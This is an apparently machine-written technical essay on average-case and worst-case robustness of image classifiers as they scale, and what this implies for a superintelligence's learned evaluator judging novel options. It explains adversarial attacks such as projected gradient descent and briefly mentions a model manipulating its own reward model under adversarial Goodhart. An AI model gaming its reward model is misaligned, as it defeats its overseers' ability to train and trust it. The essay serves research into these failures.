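# Average-case and worst-case robustness as AI models scale, and what each implies for AI values in new situations

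## Two meanings of robustness and the question about new options

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps working when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from. Researchers measure it in two ways. Average-case robustness is how well a system performs on inputs from a changed distribution that nobody has optimised against it, such as photographs from a new source or speech from a noisy street. Worst-case robustness is how well it performs on the most damaging input within a stated set of allowed inputs. A system can have good average-case robustness and still fail completely in the worst case. Larger models with more training data have mostly improved on average-case robustness, but increasing size has improved worst-case robustness much less reliably.

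A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, may think of plans and arrangements that no person has considered. It would have to rank them by values it learned from familiar cases. Whether good behaviour on familiar cases is a reason for confidence about the new ones depends partly on whether the new ones resemble average-case or worst-case tests.

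### A classifier and its error rate

An image classifier is a function f that takes a photograph x and returns a label, such as "toucan". Its developers do not write the function by hand. They choose a general form, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. In the standard theory the examples are random draws from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where y is the correct label. D is the training distribution. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its expected value is the error rate:

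Ordinary loss = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Developers don't have D itself, so they estimate this number on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning assumes that a low test error means a similarly low error on future examples from D. Even where this assumption holds, it applies only to examples from D.

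### New photographs

Recht and colleagues tested how much a small departure from D affects accuracy. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took images uploaded to the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, in a similar period, had paid workers verify the labels under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. Classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, because chance could not explain a drop that large and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

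This is a natural distribution shift: a difference between training and test data that arises without an attacker. The formal measure of average-case robustness is the ordinary loss with a second distribution, D′, in place of the first:

Average-case loss = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D′

D′ can also be artificial. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including blur, fog and digital compression, each at five levels of severity. This is an average-case test because every classifier was tested on the same corrupted pictures, and nobody chose the corruptions to exploit a particular network's weaknesses.

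One classifier can serve for both measures. CLIP, from the company OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, report that a large version of it labels 76.6% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly and 70.9% of those in ImageNetV2. It loses under six points. (CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labelled examples, so strictly both sets lie outside its training distribution, and ImageNet serves as the reference.)

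### Altered photographs

The same researchers then altered the ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which normally leaves a picture looking the same to a person. Within that limit, they searched for the alteration that would make CLIP fail. Its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0% on ImageNet, and also to 0% on ImageNetV2 and four other collections of images. An input found by searching for what makes a particular system fail is called an adversarial example.

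Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula. Let S be the set of allowed changes δ, here every alteration of at most 4 steps per colour value:

Worst-case loss = E[max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

The formula finds the most damaging allowed change to each photograph, then averages over photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich write a common variant with the search outside the average, which, taken literally, means a single change must fool the classifier on all photographs at once. Putting the search inside makes the attacker stronger because they can tailor the change to each photograph.

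Suppose one in a billion of the allowed changes to a photograph would fool the classifier. A random change will almost never fool it, so the photograph adds almost nothing to the average loss over random changes. Its worst-case loss is still 1, because the inner maximum depends only on whether a bad change exists.

The set S is far too large to check in full. Attackers usually compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, step in the direction that raises it, move the result back into S if it has left, and repeat. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, can miss the worst change, and Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found it. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. This hardly matters for CLIP, whose accuracy the attack already reduced to zero, but it matters a good deal for a classifier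 that still scores well under attack, because a better attack may lower its score.

Some classifiers do withstand inputs designed to make them fail. Adversarial training generates such inputs against the current model throughout training and teaches it to answer them correctly, which directly minimises the worst-case loss. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, this way from the start and compared it with TeCoA, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that received brief adversarial training on ImageNet after its original training.

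| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, altered | ImageNetV2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 70.9% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 49.4% |

ΔCLIP is a bigger network trained on more data than the original, so several differences could explain its results. TeCoA is the cleaner comparison because it starts from OpenAI's own pre-trained network. It raises worst-case accuracy from zero to 42.5% but does almost seven points worse than the original on the new photographs, so an intervention can move the two kinds of robustness in opposite directions.

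A test is adversarial if it is built by searching for a model's failures, even when no image has been altered. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes two such tests in its testbed. ImageNet-A contains only unaltered web photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Another test takes neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people, and scores each classifier on the frame it handles worst. Each search targets a particular model, and other models may not share its failures. OpenAI's CLIP, which was not used to filter ImageNet-A, scores 77.5% on it.

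### The contrast as a claim about scale

"Scale" here means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used in training. "Scale alone" means increasing these without any training aimed at resisting attack. An early explicit statement that scale alone affects the two kinds of robustness differently appears in a comment thread from November 2022, where the computer scientist Boaz Barak was answering readers of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, his essay with Edelman on the limits of AI's strategic advantage. Another commenter had objected that nobody knew whether adversarial weakness would persist with further scaling. The commenter said that the little research available pointed to improvement, and that the steady failure of defences might only show that small networks are impossible to defend.

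Barak replied that the failure of defences for small models is no evidence that size alone would protect large ones, and pointed to a public set of interactive plots in which each dot is an image classifier. Under natural shift, the models with more training data performed better than the general trend, an advantage called effective robustness. Two CLIP models stood out, with about 60% and 63% accuracy on ordinary pictures and about 53% and 55% on shifted ones. Under adversarial perturbation, however, most of the models with extra data fell below the trend, and adversarial training and other purpose-built defences did much better than extra data.

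The observation was about data and the argument was about model size, so Barak assumed that, to a first approximation, more data and a bigger model have similar effects. The plots could not test this assumption, and they covered only image classifiers. Barak also granted that more varied training data eliminates some kinds of attack.

Barak's later work also complicates the contrast. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), with Barak among the lead authors, tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini with more computation when answering. Although the models had no adversarial training for the tasks, many attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. In many cases the success rate tended to zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu,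 Xiang et al., 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models when the attacker could not see the reasoning, but longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack when the intermediate steps were visible. Longer reasoning differs from scale in the sense above, but it is a general capability that nobody built as a defence, and a superintelligence would presumably have plenty of it.

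### Learned evaluators and Goodhart's law

A learned evaluator is a trained model, or a value function inside a larger system, that scores options. A classifier's mistakes end with a wrong label, but a learned evaluator's mistakes have further effects because something else acts on its scores. The usual example is a reward model. Developers train it on people's judgments of a language model's answers, then use its scores to train the language model further. The score is a proxy for what people want, and according to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for the proxy.

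In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) assign each possible state s of the world a true value G(s), which the decision-maker cannot observe, and a proxy score M(s), which they can. The decision-maker accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the selection pressure, and so does comparing more options before taking the one with the highest score. If M is just G plus random noise, the chosen state's true value will usually be lower than its score, but states with higher scores will still tend to have higher true values. Two other mechanisms matter more here.

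Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the observed range, as when someone fits a straight line to a gentle curve and then extends it far beyond the data. Or the world may behave differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed. Its relation to height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned correctly near the ground fails higher up. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, describes the same failure as optimisation that moves outside the range of typical cases.

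Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the decision-maker's proxy is M = G + X, where G is the decision-maker's goal and X is error. The second agent knows this and favours states in which the product of X and its own goal is high. Across all possible states, that product is uncorrelated with the second agent's goal. But the decision-maker keeps only states with high M, where X tends to be positive, and among those states a high product goes with a high value for the second agent, so the selection ends up serving the second agent's goal.

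*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the forum post in which Garrabrant first proposed the scheme, points out that the extremal kind is defined statistically and the adversarial kind in terms of agents. One failure can therefore be both, and Manheim and Garrabrant list extremal effects among the tools an adversary may use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the adversary is the model being trained, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when it actively manipulates its own reward model. The paper considers its models too weak to do this and warns that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

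Later work has made part of the scheme exact. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal, particularly its tail (how often very large gaps occur), and that a long tail makes the strong form more likely. According to the review of earlier work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper and one other show that whether the law holds depends on how thick the gap's tail is relative to the goal's.

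### What an invented option resembles

Suppose a superintelligence with a learned evaluator is considering how a large society might live, and it comes up with an arrangement we can call the rotating towns. There are no permanent cities or national governments. Every ten years a lottery regroups the population into new towns of a few thousand people, and each town writes its own laws. This might end inherited privilege and old feuds, but it might also break up most friendships and leave nobody responsible for anything that takes longer than ten years. No society has lived this way, and no one's judgment of it is in the training data. The arrangement is a self-generated option, meaning one that the system itself conceives and considers. Scoring it requires value extrapolation, which means applying values learned from familiar cases to a case unlike any of them.

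The rotating towns may be like a new photograph: strange, but nobody designed them to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. If so, the average-case loss over strange arrangements is what matters, and the record of larger models on shifted data is encouraging evidence.

Or they may be like an altered photograph. The system may have compared millions of arrangements and kept the rotating towns because they scored highest, and an evaluator's overestimates are likely to be among its highest scores. If so, the average matters much less than whether the search can reach a badly overrated arrangement. The inner maximum measures this worst case.

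Both comparisons fit badly in places. The attacker on CLIP maximises the error, while the planner maximises the score, which is true value plus error. The planner's search finds mostly good options if arrangements differ greatly in true value and the errors are small, but if a few errors are enormous, it finds the options with those errors. This is nearer to extremal Goodhart than to an attack, unless some part of the system is optimising for the evaluator to be wrong. Whether a planner would in effect attack its own values is disputed. The allowed inputs also differ, because an altered photograph stays within 4 steps of a picture whose label everyone knows, whereas the rotating towns are not a slightly modified version of any society that people have already judged. The comparison with Recht and colleagues' new photographs fits badly because they could get correct labels by paying people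 to look at the photographs.

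## Theory: how errors can become rare and stay close

CLIP labelled about three quarters of ordinary pictures correctly but none of the slightly altered ones. This is geometrically possible because, in a space with very many dimensions, errors can be rare and still lie close to almost every correctly labelled input.

### A flat boundary under random noise

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of n = 150,528 numbers, or one point in n-dimensional space. Let each number run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary and gives each side a different label. Take an image that it labels correctly, at distance r from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise to each number, meaning an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Assume that the noise never changes the correct label.

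Movement parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. Gaussian noise behaves the same way in every direction. That part is therefore a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has, and the classifier errs when it exceeds r. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. The accuracy on noisy copies of the image is Φ(r/σ), and turning this round gives

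r = σ × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under noise)

The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√n, which for σ = 0.1 is 0.1 × 388, or about 38.8. This is far longer than the part of the noise that points towards the boundary.

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 104 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 82 |

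Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% moves the boundary only 1.6 times further away. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million. The probability that a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ exceeds a large value r shrinks roughly as exp(−r²/2σ²), so the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/error.

For comparison, the attack on CLIP is allowed to move an image of this size by a distance of up to 6.1. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be under 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

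### Where the flat picture is too simple

The error rate in the formula is for noisy copies of one image, not for a test set. A classifier that gets 99% of test photographs right may do much better or much worse than 99% on noisy copies of any one of them.

Real boundaries also curve, so the nearest error can be much farther or much closer than the error rate under random noise would imply. Suppose a classifier erred only on points more than 38.96 away from the clean image. About 1% of noisy copies would land there, the same rate as for a flat boundary only 0.23 away. If the classifier instead erred only in a tiny pocket right beside the image, random noise would almost never hit it.

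Part of the argument holds without any assumption about the boundary, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. If the error rate under noise, μ, is below one half, the median of that distance is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), and a flat boundary achieves this maximum. In the example with errors only beyond 38.96, a typical noisy copy is 38.8 from the clean image, so it is about 0.16 from an error.

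For the clean image itself, the question is empirical. Ford and colleagues tested five networks, three on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and two on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

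The agreement is looser for single images. With σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle label found an error at 0.189, but an attack free to use any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An adversarially trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a clear exception. It withstood small changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate under noise (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3).

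Ford and colleagues conclude that average-case and worst-case research address essentially the same problem, and their results support this for Gaussian noise and small changes. But under the formula linking the two, a large improvement in one kind of robustness can correspond to a barely noticeable improvement in the other.

### Robust learning can need more data

So far the classifier has been fixed. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples a learner needs to find a robust classifier. In their main model, points of one class scatter around a centre θ and points of the other around −θ, with Gaussian noise in each of d coordinates. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier that uses this example as its estimate of θ will, with high probability, misclassify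 at most 1% of points.

If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, then, ignoring constant factors, any learning method needs at least ε²√d / log d examples, and averaging ε²√d examples is enough. For d = 150,528, √d is 388. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is small enough in every coordinate that the attacker can subtract all of it from points of one class and add it to points of the other. The two classes then look the same given the examples the learner has seen, so no classifier can beat guessing.

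The attacker uses one fixed shift per class and doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose. The bound therefore also covers a data shift that nobody tailored to a particular model, provided it is the worst shift for that data.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second data model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness as well. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network reduced the number of examples it needed on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, against about 87% on ordinary ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that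 the dataset may be too small.

### Smooth fitting can need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive how large a model must be to fit its training data robustly. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. If L is small, a small change to the input can't change the output much. They prove that if a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its L must be at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes roughly n × d parameters, compared with roughly n to fit them at all.

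The proof is a counting argument. On the kind of data the theorem assumes, the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so a function chosen before the labels are seen can rarely match labels that jump between +1 and −1. Its chance of matching all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For even one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

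The theorem has three assumptions. First, the parameters are not enormous, and small changes in them change the function only slightly. Second, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the clustering property just used, or are a mixture of groups that do. Third, the labels contain some real noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without the clustering property.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this highly speculative because it requires a guess at the "effective" dimension of photographs, which they put a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of colour values. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version of the theorem with explicit constants, and its lower bound on L carries a factor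 of at most 1/512. Since p depends on the square of L, the parameter count this version guarantees is at least 260,000 times smaller than n × d suggests. The true requirement may be much higher than this guaranteed minimum, since proofs of this kind often have loose constants, but the ImageNet figure is an extrapolation from the shape of the law.

The law also establishes that size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A big enough model can express a smooth function that fits the data, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find it.

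### Predictive features that people do not use

A different explanation starts from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly positive, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. Because ordinary training rewards accuracy, it rewards both kinds equally.

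To show that real datasets contain such features, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". Then they trained a new network only on pictures like this and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they had picked each target label at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every class a fixed wrong target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must therefore have carried information that helps identify real cats.

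They also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relies on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

This explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no such features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. The difference matters for scale because better learning might remove a bug, but a more capable learner can be expected to pick up predictive features. It is a philosophical question whether relying on such a feature is a mistake, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether these features are artefacts or real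 knowledge that people lack.

### Features that share neurons

Since 2025, several papers have traced adversarial examples to how networks store features. A layer with m neurons can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but networks often represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When a network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap.

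Superposition causes little interference on typical inputs but can cause much more in the worst case. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others. A natural input that fully activates five of them disturbs the target by at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 400 by only 0.1 each, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, disturbs it by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2, even though the overall size of the activation is about the same in both cases.

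Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could control the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

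Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, more superposition made networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. An adversarially trained toy model given 30 strong features and 70 weak ones dropped exactly the weak ones. However, Elimadi chose the feature strengths by hand and tested only settings where adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

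Larger networks complicate the account. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that as network capacity grows, adversarial training shifts from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the weakness.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, which attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. It also rejects the idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike any natural data, because earlier work found adversarial examples among natural-looking inputs too.

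### The claimed trade-off with accuracy

If classifiers gain accuracy from fragile features, making them robust should reduce their accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is hard to change. The task also has a large number d of weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 whose mean is shifted towards the label by η, which can be as small as 3/√d. Each weak feature is barely informative, but averaging them all gives over 99% accuracy. However, an attacker can shift each one by 2η, which moves its mean towards the wrong label. With d = 150,528 and η = 3/√d, that shift is only about 0.015, compared with a standard deviation of 1.

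Any classifier for this task with an ordinary error rate of δ is provably at most 19δ accurate under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data can't remove the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, because it comes from the task itself.

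The argument is weakest in assuming that real tasks are like this. Ilyas and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the trade-off paper, describe very similar settings in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds this classifier, but ordinary training doesn't. People also recognise most altered photographs easily, although Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore fragile but useful features. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the conflict to shortcuts that hold only in the training environment, and argues that a model relying on the causes of the label would avoid it. This would work only where those causes predict the label well enough on their own.

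In practice, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies. TeCoA lost more accuracy on the newer photographs than on ImageNet itself. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with the most severe contrast change. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Chen and colleagues proved that more training data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robustly trained and standard models. The evidence for a trade-off under current training methods is much stronger than the evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable.

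### What the theories predict for scale

The flat-boundary formula predicts that scale alone will improve worst-case robustness, but slowly. If larger models make fewer errors under noise, their nearest errors must generally be farther away, but only by the small amounts in the table.

The theories disagree about whether enough scale would eventually make models robust. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, plain averaging becomes robust without adversarial training once there is enough data. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a standard linear classifier with unlimited data still scores below 1% under attack, while adversarial training raises its score to 95%. Which result better describes real data depends on whether those data contain many weak features that are useful but easy to reverse. The relabelled-picture experiment is fairly direct evidence that image datasets contain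 such features, which favours the view that scale alone would not be enough.

Bubeck and Sellke's law gives more reason to hope that scale combined with adversarial training will improve robustness, since a small model may have no robust solution for training to find. Measured scaling laws are needed to estimate how much each increase in size then helps. Superposition gives no clear forecast, because its effect depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions. Larger models have more dimensions but also represent more features, and Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that the problem persists for this reason.

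### Options that differ in meaning

All the results about distance need a rule for which changes preserve the right answer, and there is no such rule for proposals about how to live. If the rotating towns held their lottery every year instead of every ten, only one number in the description would change, but a tolerable arrangement might become miserable. Rewording the whole proposal would change almost every character but not its merits. None of these theorems gives the distance to a badly overrated arrangement or the probability of encountering one.

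Some of the mechanisms still apply, because they don't require changes to be small. In familiar societies, long-lasting institutions may go together with accountable government, so an evaluator could learn to score permanence as if it were accountability. It would then misjudge the rotating towns even if no one attacked it.

Superposition can also cause errors in new situations, because interference depends on which features are active together, and a new situation may combine features in ways the training data never did. In the example with 400 overlapping features, the disturbance reached 2 because the attacker had chosen every sign. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and typically sum to about 0.1. Even the most disturbed of a million random combinations would reach only about 0.5. On this simplified arithmetic, a situation that is merely unfamiliar poses little danger,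 and selecting from a large random pool poses more, but the largest errors require a search that can adjust many features at once in whatever direction raises the score.

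## Tests on naturally shifted data

Researchers measure how often models fail under natural shift by collecting new labelled examples and running existing models on them. Most of these studies use photographs, and only a few recent ones test anything related to values.

### Accuracy on the line

The standard tool is a scatter plot with one dot per model. The horizontal axis shows the model's accuracy on an ordinary test set, usually ImageNet, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on a shifted one, such as ImageNetV2. Both axes use a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x with ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale, models trained on the same data often fall close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

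The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy, β(x), for any model with ordinary accuracy x. Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as the model's height above this prediction:

Effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The paper explains the idea with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, a loss of 5 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, a loss of 14. Calculating effective robustness requires a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, so suppose the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and A is 8.3 points above it. B's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. B is 5.8 points below the line, although it scores slightly higher than A on the shifted data.

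The same imaginary line helps to separate two claims about scale. One is that accuracy on shifted data rises as models get bigger and see more data. The other is that the gap to ordinary accuracy closes. Here is what happens to a model that improves while staying exactly on the line:

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Shifted errors ÷ ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 1.67 |
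| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points | 1.82 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point | 1.98 |

Effective robustness is zero in every row, yet accuracy on shifted data rises a great deal. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but only because both scores are approaching 100%. The ratio of the error rate on shifted data to the ordinary error rate rises steadily. The higher accuracy helps anyone who wants few mistakes in total. It is less reassuring to someone who has tested a system only on familiar cases and wants to know how far the result carries over, because the error rate on shifted data is still almost double the one they measured.

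### The 2020 comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). It predicted accuracy nearly as well (r² = 0.95) on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds. Newer network designs did better on shifted data, but only by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy predicted.

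Most methods meant to make models more robust also left them near the line. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and for deliberate attacks the correlation was about zero (−0.05).

The main exceptions had far more training data. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, instead of the usual 1,000, was 2.1 points above the line. Several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, and one trained on Google's collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above. These gains are small. The last network's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicted. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

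To test the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full dataset. Training on less data lowered accuracy on both tests, but the models stayed on the same line. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. They warned that ImageNet might be too small to show an effect that appears only in much larger datasets.

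### CLIP and the variety of its data

CLIP, released in 2021, had an accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only about half that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which difference explained the smaller drop.

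"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" first tested whether learning from language explained the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with plain class labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, the two models were about equally accurate on shifted data, and both were far less accurate there than CLIP.

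In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues started from YFCC, a collection of about 15 million web photographs on which CLIP-style training does give effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it class names using the 11% of photographs whose captions contained exactly one class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and the two had similar effective robustness. Varying the text prompts and the type of training loss also made little difference. On dataset size, they relied on the earlier experiments with random fractions of the data, which showed that more of the same data does not raise effective robustness.

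"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" concluded that the greater variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness. The experiments show convincingly that the source of the images matters. It is plausible that variety is the reason, but the experiments compared whole collections and did not test variety separately. Size and variety are also hard to separate in practice. A developer who collects ten times as many web images will usually collect new kinds of images too, so scaling up can raise effective robustness even if quantity alone doesn't.

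### More than one reference test

Effective robustness depends on which test set is treated as unshifted. ImageNet lies outside CLIP's training distribution, so CLIP's ImageNet score may understate how well it does on data like its training data. If so, the line predicts too low a score on the shifted test, and CLIP looks robust by comparison.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that changing the ordinary test set can reverse which models seem more robust. The paper compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC.

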